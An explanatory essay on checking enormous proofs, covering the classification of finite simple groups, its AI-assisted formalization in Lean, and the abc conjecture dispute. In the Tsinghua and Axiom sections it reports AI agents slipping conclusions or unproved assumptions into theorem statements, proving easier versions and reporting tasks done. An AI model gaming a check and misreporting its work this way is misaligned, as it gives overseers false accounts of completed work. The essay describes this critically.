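In 1972 the American group theorist Daniel Gorenstein proposed a sixteen-step program for the rest of the classification. It divides groups mainly by the structure of the centralizers of their involutions. In groups of component type, some centralizer contains a large piece that is simple or nearly simple, after ignoring a normal subgroup of odd size. These include most alternating groups and many groups of Lie type. In groups of characteristic 2 type, the important subgroups are dominated by elements whose order is a power of 2, as in groups of matrices over a number system with 2, 4 or 8 elements. Groups too small for either approach needed separate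 treatment.

A normal subgroup of odd size can hide the structure that the argument needs. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) gives the definition that group theorists used to deal with this problem. O(G) denotes the largest normal subgroup of G with an odd number of elements. G is unbalanced if, for some involution t in G, the corresponding subgroup of t's centralizer is not inside O(G).

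The even shuffles of seven cards give an example. Let t swap cards 1 and 2 and also swap cards 3 and 4. The three rotations of cards 5, 6 and 7 commute with t, and they form a normal subgroup of its centralizer, the group of all even shuffles that commute with t. The whole group is simple, so its own largest normal subgroup of odd order contains only the shuffle that does nothing, and the group is therefore unbalanced. The Unbalanced Group Theorem identifies all the groups with this property, so authors working on component type could cite it and assume that the rest are balanced. John Walter published a proof in 1986, and it went unchallenged for forty years.

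Most of the papers depend on others in this way, so a reader who wanted to check one in full would have had to look up the theorems it cites, and then the theorems behind those. The authors worked at different times and for different purposes, and *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that they often left dependencies unstated and used different definitions. A referee who checked only one article could not have found a mismatch with an article in another journal.

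### The quasithin gap

The proof divides groups of characteristic 2 type further by size, which it measures by counting independent p-elements, for an odd prime p, that commute with one another inside the subgroups dominated by powers of 2. If some odd prime gives at least three, general methods apply, because the argument can compare what happens around each of them. If no odd prime gives more than two, the group is called quasithin, and there are too few such elements for those methods to work. The quasithin case was also unlikely to be routine because it includes several sporadic groups, among them some of the Mathieu groups.

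Geoffrey Mason, a mathematician at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had taken on the quasithin groups and written about 800 unpublished pages. Gorenstein counted the case as done when he announced the classification in 1983, but Mason's manuscript was incomplete. By the mid-1990s specialists knew that a substantial part of the proof did not exist in writing.

Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with their own proof, which fills two volumes and 1,221 pages. It covers only one case of one branch of the classification but is almost five times as long as Feit and Thompson's paper. As expected, they found no new simple groups.

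Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon repaired another omission in 2008. The work on groups of component type had to consider every possible component, including the covers of each simple group. A cover is a larger group with an extra layer of elements that commute with everything, and a number called the Schur multiplier limits the size of this layer. For M₂₂, one of the Mathieu groups, Nicholas Burgoyne and Paul Fong calculated the multiplier as 3 in 1966 and corrected it to 6 in 1968, but Pierre Mazet showed in 1979 that it is 12. Anyone who trusted the figure 6 had no reason to consider covers with a layer of 4 or 12 elements, so the original proof left out a case involving a cover of M₂₂. Checking only the reasoning in the paper that left out the case could not have revealed the omission.

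### A theorem in use before it had a proof

Researchers in number theory, geometry and combinatorics used the classification before these repairs were made, because it reduces a question about all finite groups to checking a list. They needed only the statement of the theorem, which fits on a page.

They also had some reason to believe it. Specialists who had worked through the neighboring cases expected the same result as Mason in the quasithin case. No new sporadic group had appeared since the 1970s, although that is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an earlier gap lasted nearly a century. Émile Mathieu found the first five in the 1860s and 1870s, and Zvonimir Janko found the sixth in 1965.

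Jean-Pierre Serre was the most prominent critic. In an interview after he won the Abel Prize in 2003, he recalled arguing for years with group theorists who called the classification a theorem. When he asked about the quasithin case, they told him it was not a gap, only something that nobody had written up yet. Serre saw no difference, and by the ordinary standard of mathematics he was right, since a reader cannot check an unwritten proof.

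Aschbacher was more forgiving. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) quotes him as saying that a very long and complicated argument is impossible to write without mistakes. He also argued that any one mistake would almost certainly be fixable, so the theorem itself was almost certainly true. Every gap found so far has been closable and none has produced a new group, which fits his conclusion. But a repair of 1,221 pages is much more than a correction, and before 2004 nobody could have shown that it would succeed.

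### The second proof and the people who understand it

Gorenstein thought the first proof needed replacing, and he started a second-generation proof with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. A small team would write up the whole argument in one series of books with one set of definitions. They knew the full list of groups from the start, so they could choose methods that suited it. nLab's *classification of finite simple groups*, an entry in an online mathematical encyclopedia, gives an expected length of 5,000 pages, a third of the original.

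The work has been slow. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume appeared. Seven of an expected eleven volumes were out by 2018, and a tenth followed in 2023, with Inna Capdeboscq as a co-author. The project relies on Aschbacher and Smith for the quasithin groups instead of redoing that part. Thomas (2015), in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*, called the task "Herculean".

The mathematicians rewriting the proof as a series of books also have limited time. Most of the people who understood the first proof in detail had helped to write it, and few younger mathematicians have replaced them. If the last experts die before the books are complete, later readers will have thousands of pages of articles and nobody to ask when a step looks wrong. A proof that depends partly on its authors' memories is harder to check, because a gap is often easy for an insider to fill and very hard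 for anyone else.

### The first piece to become a formal proof

A formal proof does not rely on an insider's memory, and the natural place to start was Feit and Thompson's odd-order theorem. A team led by Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist who had already formalized the four-color theorem, completed a formal proof in Rocq in 2012. About fifteen people worked on it over six years and wrote around 150,000 lines of code. About 40,000 of those lines prove the theorem itself, and the rest are libraries.

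Gonthier's team followed two later books rather than the 1963 paper, one by Helmut Bender and George Glauberman and the other by Thomas Peterfalvi. Together the books present the whole argument in a more orderly way, but they define one type of subgroup differently. Bender and Glauberman require a condition to hold for every one of a set of smaller subgroups, while Peterfalvi requires it for only one. The two definitions agree because a standard theorem shows that all the subgroups in the set are copies of one another, but that step has to be spelled out for a proof assistant.

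Gonthier's team settled on Peterfalvi's version. Nie and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the University of Warwick met the same mismatch in 2026, when they formalized the odd-order theorem again using AI agents in Lean. Their system kept both definitions and proved a lemma linking them. It also found that both books have the same misprint elsewhere in the definition, where they name the wrong subgroup, so comparing the books would not have revealed the error.

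The Tsinghua system started with three sources but needed twelve more, which supplied about two-thirds of the pages it eventually used. By August 2026 it had produced more than 994,000 lines of Lean, covering the odd-order theorem and three later results on the way to the classification. The longest chain of results, each depending on the next, had 458 links, although half of the results were in chains of two or fewer.

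The system introduced some of the errors itself. In one case, an agent translating a theorem from Peterfalvi's book into Lean included the theorem's conclusions among its assumptions. This made the proof trivial, and Lean accepted it. The mistake was found only when a later argument needed the theorem, because applying it required proving its conclusions first. The reviewers, also AI agents, initially sent back eleven of the fourteen sections in the first part of the book, even though Lean had already accepted the code.

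Another Lean project drew on three textbooks that all rely on a special case of a theorem by Brauer and Michio Suzuki. None of them proves it, according to the project's page on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages. The project had to build a whole branch of representation theory to prove that case.

In 2024, a participant in a Zulip discussion (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024) thought that formally proving the full classification was hopeless for humans because the proof was so long, and suggested it as a standard challenge for AI. On September 3, 2026, 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, quoted one of the Tsinghua researchers as saying that a complete formalization was still a very long way off. Axiom completed a full formalization less than two months later.

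### Twenty-four days at Axiom

Axiom's team began on October 1, 2026, and announced the result on October 26. The fullest account of their method is *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), from 机器之心, a Chinese technology outlet known in English as Machine Heart. Mathematicians and engineers drew up a blueprint with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, and dozens of AI agents claimed the tasks from a shared list. Some agents broke theorems into smaller ones, while others searched for existing results, wrote Lean proofs, reviewed statements or merged code. An agent that needed a theorem nobody had proved yet could hand it to another agent.

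The blueprint followed the first-generation proof and drew on 139 papers and books. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the finished project lists 715. As at Tsinghua, the planners could not know beforehand how much the work depended on.

Three problems slowed the project down:

1. Agents sometimes proved the wrong thing. An agent with the task of proving a theorem would add an unproved assumption to the statement, prove the easier version and report the task as done. Lean accepted these proofs, and the team later had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on such assumptions.
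2. Lean could not keep up. A change to a basic theorem meant checking everything that used it again, so the engineers built a system that let agents reuse results that Lean had already checked.
3. The tasks were too large. On October 13, three days after the agents had proved that the Monster is simple, the team completed only one milestone all day, although dozens of agents were still producing proofs. Nobody could tell how much of the remaining work those proofs covered. The team split the hard theorems into smaller tasks and made the agents explain how the pieces would combine to give the result.

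The first and third problems arose in combining the parts, and Lean could not detect either from the individual proofs. The agents were good at checking individual parts long before the project was organized well enough for those checks to together prove a theorem. Once the parts were in one library, Lean could also check the combination, because a theorem with an extra assumption cannot be used until somebody proves the assumption.

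The result is about 43.1 million lines of Lean containing 2.05 million definitions and theorems. About 1.2 million of the lines came from the Tsinghua project. Axiom's code has nearly 2,900 lines for each page of the original articles. Gonthier's team wrote about 590 lines, including libraries, for each page of Feit and Thompson, though lines in different systems are only roughly comparable.

### What the agents found in the old papers

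Axiom's agents noticed hundreds of discrepancies in the published proof. Most were typographical errors, mistakes in tables or missing hypotheses. The company counts 34 as noteworthy.

One error was in the volumes by Aschbacher and Smith that closed the quasithin gap. A lemma there states that two quantities are equal. An agent found that for SL₂(5), a group of 120 elements, one of them is 1 but would have to be 2 for the lemma to hold. Replacing the equality with an inequality makes the lemma true, but a later argument used the equality, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the cases this left open.

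The most serious problem was in Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Walter assumed that applying a certain operation to any group in a particular family of simple groups, then picking out the simple group that results, always gives another member of the family. The agents found that this fails for PSL₂(49).

The elements of PSL₂(49) are 2 × 2 matrices of determinant 1 over a number system with 49 elements, with a matrix and its negative counted as the same. This number system contains a smaller one with 7 elements, much as the complex numbers contain the real numbers, and raising every number to the seventh power works like complex conjugation. It is an involution, since doing it twice changes nothing, and it fixes exactly the 7 numbers in the smaller system. The matrices it fixes therefore give a group whose simple part is PSL₂(7). Walter had explicitly excluded PSL₂(7)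 from his family, so his argument fails at this step.

The theorem is true, as Cook stresses in explaining why Axiom's paper is named after it and not after the classification. But the agents needed another proof. Taking one from the second-generation series would have added many new dependencies, according to 虎嗅网. So the team consulted Lyons and Solomon, who had worked on the original classification in the 1970s. A theory that Solomon published in 1976 suggested a different route, which the agents followed to prove a new theorem that Axiom calls "Preservation of simple tops". It shows that, under the conditions the proof needs, certain simple pieces survive when one passes from one subgroup to another. Axiom's 35-page paper combines it with known results to recover the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

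After the formalization was complete, Axiom's mathematicians noticed a shorter argument that uses first-generation methods and doesn't need the new theorem. They kept the theorem in the project anyway. The episode supports Aschbacher's view that errors in the classification tend to be fixable. But the repair owed much to two people who still remembered the subject, which shows why the shortage of experts was a reasonable worry.

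Walter's false claim is an error that is particularly hard for separate readers to catch. It fails only for special members of an infinite family, so a reader who tried a few typical examples would probably have seen it hold. Mathematicians had relied on the proof's conclusion for decades, and because that conclusion was correct, they never ran into a contradiction that would have made them recheck the proof.

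### What the formal theorem rests on

Axiom's final theorem is that every finite simple group is the same, up to relabeling its elements, as one of the groups on an explicit list. Lean's kernel has checked the proof, which uses only the standard axioms and has no unproved steps, so a person only has to check the list.

Writing the theorem's statement in a formal language is not hard in itself. Van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, stated it in Lean seven years before Axiom had a proof, using an axiom that let him omit the proofs of theorems. He defined most of the sporadic groups by listing generators and the rules they obey, but a reader cannot easily tell from such a list whether it describes the intended group.

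Axiom's statement is in Tau Ceti, a library of Lean code that AI systems wrote. Its file depends on more than 250,000 lines, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. These include definitions of most of the sporadic groups, because Mathlib does not yet have them. In November 2026 the Xena blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully. He considered the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that those definitions are right.

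Using the proof to check the definitions in the theorem's statement sounds circular, but it does rule out one kind of mistake. If the definition of the Monster accidentally described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and have no proof, like the misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem. A proof therefore shows that no simple group is missing from the list because of a faulty definition.

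The proof does not show that the list is free of extra entries. If the definition of one family were so loose that it included every finite group, the theorem would be true but worthless, and its proof would be very short. The actual proof runs to 43 million lines, so an error that large is unlikely. But a subtler error, such as a family that admits a few groups it shouldn't, would leave the proof just as long. To rule that out, somebody has to read the 5,600 lines, or prove separately that every group on the list is simple, as the agents did for the Monster.

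## The abc conjecture: a disputed step and no agreed way to check it

When Serre complained about the quasithin case, the group theorists he was arguing with admitted that nobody had written it up. In the dispute over the abc conjecture, the two sides don't agree on whether the proof has a gap. Shinichi Mochizuki, a number theorist at Kyoto University's Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences, released the proof in 2012. Since 2018 two prominent critics have said that a step near the end fails, and Mochizuki still says they misunderstood it.

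### Adding and multiplying

The conjecture is about equations a + b = c between positive whole numbers with no common factor. The radical of such an equation is the product of all the different primes that divide a, b or c, with each prime counted once. It is usually much larger than c. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, so the radical is 330. For 1 + 8 = 9, the only primes are 2 and 3, so the radical is 6, which is smaller than 9.

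Exceptions like 1 + 8 = 9 are rare, but there are infinitely many, because 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ is an exception for every positive whole number n. 9ⁿ − 1 is always a multiple of 8, and the factor 8 contributes only a 2 to the radical, so the radical is at most 3 × (9ⁿ − 1)/4, which is less than 9ⁿ.

The conjecture limits how far c can exceed the radical. The quality of a triple is the power to which we must raise the radical to get c. For 1 + 8 = 9 it is about 1.23, because 6^1.23 is about 9. *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (O'Neil, 2012) gives the conjecture as the claim that, for every ε > 0, only finitely many triples have c greater than the radical to the power 1 + ε. This would mean that only finitely many have a quality above 1.1, only finitely many above 1.01, and so on.

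The highest quality anyone has found belongs to

2 + 3¹⁰ × 109 = 23⁵.

Here c is 6,436,343 and the radical is 2 × 3 × 23 × 109 = 15,042, so the quality is about 1.63. The conjecture allows finitely many triples above any given quality greater than 1, so neither this triple nor any list of triples, however long, could refute it. Neither side can therefore settle the dispute with a computer search.

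The conjecture is useful because many equations can be turned into triples. Suppose xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ for positive whole numbers with no common factor. The radical of the triple (xⁿ, yⁿ, zⁿ) is at most xyz, which is less than z³, so its quality is more than n/3. If no triple had a quality of 2 or more, Fermat's Last Theorem would follow for every n from 6 up. The abc conjecture doesn't guarantee that limit, but it would leave only finitely many counterexamples with n of 4 or more.

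### Four papers that readers could not divide up

Mochizuki posted four papers on his website on August 30, 2012. They ran to more than 500 pages and came from over a decade of solitary work, according to Scientific American's *Math Mystery*. The published versions fill 719 journal pages. He called his theory inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT.

The classification of finite simple groups is many times longer than Mochizuki's proof, but a hundred people divided it up because any group theorist could read the statement of a theorem about centralizers without reading its proof. Mochizuki's statements are much harder to read in isolation because he invented much of the vocabulary, including Hodge theaters, prime-strips, Frobenioids and the log-theta-lattice. The link at the center of his argument comes in five variants. The third paper uses terms from the first two, which depend on his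 earlier work. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) lists the earlier results that the proof needs, which take up seventeen papers.

The interfaces were therefore as hard to understand as the proofs behind them. A referee who took one lemma from the third paper would have had to learn most of the theory just to know what the lemma claimed. Project LANA (2026), an international team that has studied the theory since 2023, says in its interim report that many outside experts could not find the key points of the argument or tell what they would have to check to be sure of the whole proof.

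Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and blogger, argued three months after the release that it was Mochizuki's job to convince other mathematicians, because an argument that has convinced only its author is not yet a proof. Colleagues who supported him, such as Go Yamashita and Yuichiro Hoshi, wrote surveys and held seminars to explain the theory, and there were international workshops from 2015 on. His supporters also warned readers not to rely on their existing intuitions about arithmetic geometry, the field that the theory was supposed to extend. That may have been good advice, but it made the theory harder to judge, because experts normally use those intuitions to notice a suspicious step.

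Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist at the University of California, San Diego, attended a 2015 workshop at Oxford where many newcomers read and presented Mochizuki's earlier papers. He recalls in ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) that he found the workshop enlightening, but that it did not lead to a breakthrough in understanding.

### Two number systems that share only multiplication

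Mochizuki approaches the abc conjecture through elliptic curves, which have equations such as y² = x(x − a)(x + b). Each triple (a, b, c) gives one of these curves, and the conjecture follows from a good enough bound on h, a measure of the curve's size.

To bound h, it would be enough to show that multiplying it by N hardly changes it, meaning that Nh ≤ h + C, where N is at least 2 and C is fairly small. Subtracting h from both sides and dividing by N − 1 gives h ≤ C/(N − 1). If N is 11 and C is 50, for example, h is at most 5.

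This works for curves with a special structure called a global multiplicative subspace. An ordinary map leads from such a curve to a second curve whose size is N times as large. The map also limits how much the two sizes can differ, which gives the inequality. Almost no curves have this structure, so Mochizuki needed a substitute for the map.

He instead links two copies of the same arithmetic setting, matching a number q in one copy with a power of q in the other. Raising to a power preserves multiplication, since (xy)² = x²y², but not addition, since (1 + 1)² is 4 and 1² + 1² is 2. The two copies can therefore share only part of their structure.

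LANA's interim report illustrates this with a toy example that uses two number systems. The first is the integers. The second is the polynomials in a variable T with coefficients 0, 1 or 2, where the coefficients wrap at 3, so that 2 + 2 = 1 and 2 is the same as −1.

Every nonzero integer is, up to sign, a product of primes. Likewise, every nonzero polynomial with coefficients modulo 3 is, up to sign, a product of polynomials that have leading coefficient 1 and do not factor further. There are infinitely many primes and infinitely many such polynomials, so we can pair 2 with T, 3 with T + 1, 5 with T + 2, 7 with T² + 1, and so on. Extending the pairing to products preserves multiplication, so 6 is paired with T(T + 1).

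The pairing doesn't preserve addition. In the integers, 1 + 1 is 2, which is paired with T, but in the polynomials 1 + 1 is −1. Anyone who uses the pairing therefore has to keep track of which side each number is on.

The pairing does preserve some facts that involve addition. Adding multiples of 4 to multiples of 6 in every possible way gives exactly the even numbers, because 2 is the greatest common factor of 4 and 6. The greatest common factor depends only on how the numbers factor, so the pairing preserves it. The pairing matches 4 with T² and 6 with T² + T. Their greatest common factor is T, so adding their multiples gives exactly the multiples of T.

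Mochizuki planned to calculate h in a way that would similarly remain valid across the link. If the calculation used only what the two copies share and was accurate up to a small error, it would show that Nh and h are nearly equal. According to LANA, the toy lacks counterparts of several important ideas in IUT and is no substitute for the theory.

Much of what the two copies share consists of groups of symmetries without any record of what they are symmetries of, and this loses information. Suppose we have a complete table of which shuffle results from doing any two shuffles of n cards in turn, but with the shuffles under code names. For every n except 6, we can work out which code names stand for shuffles that swap just two cards. With six cards, 15 shuffles swap one pair and 15 swap three pairs at once, and we cannot tell from the table which set is which. An algorithm that used only the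 table would have to allow for both possibilities.

### From Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12

In the real theory, each side of the link is a Hodge theater, which contains roughly a full copy of ordinary arithmetic around the elliptic curve. The link matches an object on the left, the Θ-pilot, with one on the right, the q-pilot. The q-pilot has size h. The Θ-pilot is built from q raised to the powers 1, 4, 9 and so on up to m², for a whole number m chosen at the start, so its average size is Nh, where

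N = (1² + 2² + ... + m²)/m.

If m is 5, N is 55/5 = 11.

Theorem 3.11 of the third paper describes an algorithm that starts from the data the two sides share and works out where the Θ-pilot could lie. Because the shared data leave some things undetermined, as in the example of the six cards, the algorithm produces a family of possible regions. Mochizuki groups the ambiguities into three kinds of indeterminacy. All the regions lie in a common container, where an observer on the right-hand side can measure their volumes.

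Corollary 3.12 is the claim that the volume of the q-pilot is at most the volume of a region that encloses all the possible outputs. The fourth paper estimates the volume of that region, and the abc conjecture follows from that estimate.

If every region in a family lies inside a region of volume V, none of them has a volume greater than V. So if one of them has the same volume as the q-pilot, the q-pilot's volume is at most V. But the algorithm calculated possible positions for the Θ-pilot, so the proof also has to show why one of those regions should have the q-pilot's volume.

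Mochizuki's reason is that the algorithm and the ordinary calculation are "two tautologically equivalent ways to compute" the q-pilot's volume. He bases this on three properties of the algorithm: its output remains linked to its input, its construction makes sense from either side of the link, and a procedure rather than a particular region passes across the link.

LANA's members think the first property is too vague. In the simplest sense, two objects of the kind Mochizuki links are linked if there is some way to match them up. All such objects in the argument match one another, so the claim would be true but useless. They conclude that "link" needs a more precise definition that can be written in Lean.

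### Six copies of the real line

In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto for several days of discussions with Mochizuki and Hoshi. Scholze was a number theorist at the University of Bonn who won a Fields Medal later that year, and Stix was an expert on the symmetry groups that Mochizuki uses. They then published a report arguing that the step to Corollary 3.12 fails and that "small modifications will not rescue the proof strategy".

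Their argument concerns the copies of the real number line used to measure sizes in the theory. They drew six of these in a hexagon, with three for the Θ-pilot on the left and three for the q-pilot on the right. On each side, the top line belongs to an abstract version of the pilot, the middle one to a concrete version, and the bottom one to ordinary numbers. The link joins the two top lines, and the bottom lines are identical.

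There are two routes down from the Θ-pilot at the top left of the diagram. One crosses the link to the q-pilot, goes down the right side and gives the number h. The other goes down the left side, through the concrete values h, 4h, 9h and so on up to m²h, and gives their average, Nh. Since the bottom lines are the same, the two routes should give the same number. With m = 5, that would mean 11h = h, which is false unless h is zero.

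According to Scholze and Stix, Mochizuki told them that the routes agree up to a "blurring" caused by the indeterminacies. They replied that the blurring would have to be at least as large as the mismatch, which grows roughly as m², and that the inequality would then hold trivially. The proof needs something like 11h ≤ h + C. If we may multiply the h on the right by 11 to make the routes agree, this becomes 11h ≤ 11h + C, which is true for every h.

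Mochizuki accepts that the two routes disagree. He replied that this always happens when someone works within a single number system, and that Scholze and Stix had created the problem by merging objects that his theory deliberately keeps apart. His 2026 notes give a simple example with two copies of the integers, where each number in the right-hand copy is matched with its square in the left-hand copy, so 3 on the right goes with 9 on the left. Removing the labels "left" and "right" seems to give 3 = 9, but there is no contradiction as long as the labels stay on.

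Mochizuki's critics see no need for two copies that are alike in every respect. In *On the Essential Logical Structure of Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* (2021), he calls these critics the "redundant copies school". He was still answering this objection in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* (2025), which has separate sections on supposed contradictions in the theory and on identifying copies.

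If Mochizuki's reply is right, it defeats the objection but does not prove the corollary. Keeping the labels removes the contradiction, but it also removes any obvious reason to compare sizes across the link. We can conclude nothing about a 9 on one line from a 3 on another without a valid way to compare them. The algorithm of Theorem 3.11 is supposed to provide one, so the proof still depends on whether the algorithm's output includes the q-pilot's volume.

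### Publication without agreement

The journal of Mochizuki's own institute accepted the four papers in 2020 after a long review and printed them in a special issue in 2021. Outsiders usually take publication as a sign that specialists have checked a proof, but it had little effect on this dispute. The critics thought the printed version still had the problem they described in 2018, and Mochizuki's supporters thought the critics still misunderstood the logic.

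In 2023 Nobuo Kawakami, a Japanese businessman, offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper showing an essential flaw in the theory. The prize gave skeptics a reason to write up their objections, but how convincing a reader finds an objection depends on how well they understand the disputed step.

The dispute has also affected anabelian geometry, the established field on which much of IUT is based. Researchers in this field reconstruct curves and number systems from their groups of symmetries. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* describes mathematicians who are trying to stop the dispute from overshadowing the field.

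### Joshi's third position

Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, thinks both sides are wrong about something. His argument uses p-adic numbers. For each prime p, these form a number system in which a number is small if a high power of p divides it. In the 5-adic numbers, for example, 250 is smaller than 10, because 5³ divides 250 but 5² does not divide 10.

Scholze and Stix had treated the copies in Mochizuki's theory as interchangeable. Joshi, in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, argues that p-adic arithmetic has many inequivalent versions, and that this was already implicit in work going back to the 1930s. He has built a theory on these versions and says that it includes Mochizuki's as a special case. If the copies differ in more than their labels, treating them as interchangeable loses something.

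Joshi concludes that the 2018 objection is mathematically false and that his own additions complete the proof of the abc conjecture. This differs from Mochizuki's claim because it implies that the 2012 papers need those additions. Mochizuki rejected Joshi's work as profoundly misguided, according to *Controversial math proof divides experts in bitter academic dispute*, a report on the news site Earth.com. Others have also criticized attempts to reformulate the theory, including Joshi's and those of the American mathematician Taylor Dupuy.

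His intervention gave outsiders a second long theory to check, and the person best placed to judge whether it accurately represented the first said that it did not.

### Project LANA

The idea of settling the matter in Lean came from Fumiharu Kato, a Japanese mathematician who now directs the ZEN Mathematics Center. In 2020 Scholze challenged the Lean community to formalize a difficult theorem of his own, and a team led by Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz did so in 2022. Kato heard Commelin lecture about it in 2023. Commelin had told people who asked that Lean should be used on IUT, but only if Japanese experts in the theory took part.

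Commelin, Topaz, Kedlaya and Kato therefore recruited Hoshi, Mochizuki's colleague, who had attended the 2018 meeting. Younger mathematicians joined these five core members. They called the project LANA, for "Lean for ANAbelian geometry". Kawakami, who had offered the prize for a refutation, supported it financially, though the team says it has no stake in either outcome.

The members began meeting for week-long "bootcamps" in February 2025. At the first one, they could not see in what sense the pilot that had crossed the link could be compared with the original, a problem they came to call the "wall". By July they could describe it as a question about whether two routes through a diagram agree. At a session in San Diego in February 2026, after putting a list of questions to Hoshi, they agreed on exactly where the wall was.

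The interim report of July 2026 reduces the obstacle to one equation, numbered 9-1. The equation uses two real lines, one for the sizes of pilots and the other for the volumes of regions in the container. To convert from one line to the other, we only need to know which volume goes with the pilot, and the theory provides two ways to find it.

Leaving out most of the detail, and using logarithms of volumes, the two conversions work like this:

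- The direct conversion uses ordinary arithmetic on the right-hand side of the link. The q-pilot occupies a region with log-volume −h.
- The other conversion uses only data that both sides share. It starts with some region S in the container and lets the Θ-pilot act on it, which reduces its log-volume by Nh. The result is the log-volume of S, minus Nh.

Equation 9-1 is the claim that the two conversions agree for some suitable S. That means −h equals the log-volume of S minus Nh, so the log-volume of S must be (N − 1)h.

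If N is 11 and h is 10, then S needs a log-volume of 100. If the indeterminacies allowed any region, we could always find such an S, but we would learn nothing. If they allow only regions with a log-volume of at most 50, then 10h is at most 50, so h is at most 5, which is the kind of bound the abc conjecture needs. No allowed S would then satisfy the equation for a curve with h = 10. Proving the equation for every curve would therefore amount to proving the bound, so the equation cannot be a formality.

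The LANA team believes the equation would imply Corollary 3.12, and with it the abc conjecture. They call the equation "not manifestly false" but have not proved it.

### Where LANA and the critics differ

LANA's members reconstructed the hexagon of Scholze and Stix in their own terms. They agree that its two routes give different answers, and that the factor needed to reconcile them would ruin the inequality. But they do not think that Mochizuki's argument passes through the hexagon. In their reading, he compares two calculations on the right-hand side, one of which uses the link, and never compares a pilot on the left with a pilot on the right.

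They also think that Scholze and Stix simplified too early. The critics reduced each construction to a real line before comparing them, and left out the shared groups of symmetries and the third indeterminacy. Equation 9-1 compares the constructions before they become numbers. The indeterminacies then affect which regions S are allowed. They do not rescale the real numbers directly, although the word "blurring" suggests that they do.

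Even so, LANA and the critics both locate the problem between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, and both trace it to the identification of copies of the real line. Scholze and Stix consider the strategy beyond repair, while LANA makes no claim about whether it can be repaired or how hard that would be.

Many members of LANA think the original paper contains no proof, or at least none that anybody could formalize, but the group could not reach full consensus on this. Kedlaya had concluded before he joined that the inconsistency people saw in 2018 came from a miscommunication, so he regarded the theory's status as unresolved. Topaz said in March 2026 that the team had reached the same point from several directions and could not get past it, and he could not say whether the fault was in the proof or in the team's understanding. Hoshi acknowledged that many of his colleagues felt they faced an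 insurmountable wall, and he blamed his own explanations.

LANA's conclusion is stronger evidence than another outside review would be, because the team included Hoshi, an expert from Kyoto. The team spent more than a year studying the theory, and this step in particular, and many of its members still could not follow the argument. But the theory's defenders can still say that the group needs more time. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the interim report, leaves both possibilities open. It also says, more directly than the report does, that the original papers do not clearly explain why the two calculations are equivalent, or how one of the algorithm's many possible outputs is identified with the input data.

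LANA's work also has a weakness. To make the theory readable, the team simplified several objects and relied on much of the first two papers without checking it. Its "basic prime strip", for example, leaves out some of the structure of the object it replaces. Mochizuki had accused Scholze and Stix of simplifying too much, and he could have said the same of LANA. But his notes of April 2026 adopt the term "basic prime-strip", so he seems to accept at least that simplification.

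### Lean as a common language

Mochizuki became interested in Lean in July 2025, when he attended, online, a conference that LANA's organizers held in Tokyo. He wrote to Topaz soon afterwards, and his group in Kyoto began its own formalization.

He wants a precise record in Lean that readers cannot misinterpret. He does not think the theory needs Lean to confirm it, since he considers its logic rather simple. In his account, mathematicians will not study hundreds of pages unless they already have some confidence in the theory, so they ask for a short summary. The summary makes the logic look so simple that they can't believe the abc conjecture follows from it, and he has to tell them to study the papers. He hopes that code that a machine can verify in a fraction of a second will end this cycle.

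His plan has five stages:

1. the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12;
2. the proof of Theorem 3.11, assuming the first two papers;
3. the first two papers, assuming earlier results;
4. the earlier results, from 1995 to 2015;
5. the numerical estimates, including the fourth paper.

This is a sensible way to divide the proof. Mochizuki expects that other groups, perhaps using autoformalization, could do most of the last three stages, but he thinks his own group will probably have to do the first two. In April 2026 he was still early in the first stage.

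He has also divided the disputed step itself by inserting an intermediate statement, "Theorem 3.11.5", which does not appear in the original papers. This isolates the comparison of the two pilots in the last part of the step. He was still working out where the boundaries between parts should be fourteen years after the papers came out.

After the San Diego meeting, Topaz wrote Lean code for the argument up to the wall and sent it to Mochizuki, whose group wrote more code meant to get past the wall. Mochizuki and Topaz then discussed the result online. In his April notes, Mochizuki says that the code records the logic of the final part "in a nonnegatable fashion". In its July report, LANA says that the code still contains many black boxes and that the wall remains.

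Both statements could be true of the same file. Lean lets an author assume a fact without proving it, as Axiom's agents sometimes did, so a skeleton can show that the corollary follows from its black boxes without showing that the assumptions in those boxes are true. If one of the boxes contains equation 9-1 or something equivalent, the skeleton will compile without settling the dispute.

Outsiders cannot yet check which description is fairer. Mochizuki wrote in April that his code needed more detail before its release. LANA's interim report gives July 17, 2026, as the release date for the team's own code, but a later passage says the team decided not to publish it. The university's announcement from that day mentions only the report. The release date is probably left over from an earlier plan.

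### Whether the conjecture is true

The abc conjecture could be true even if Corollary 3.12 does not follow from Theorem 3.11 in Mochizuki's proof, just as Hales and Ferguson's claim about sliding balls was true before anyone had justified it. And a proof of the conjecture by other means would not show that Mochizuki's argument is sound.

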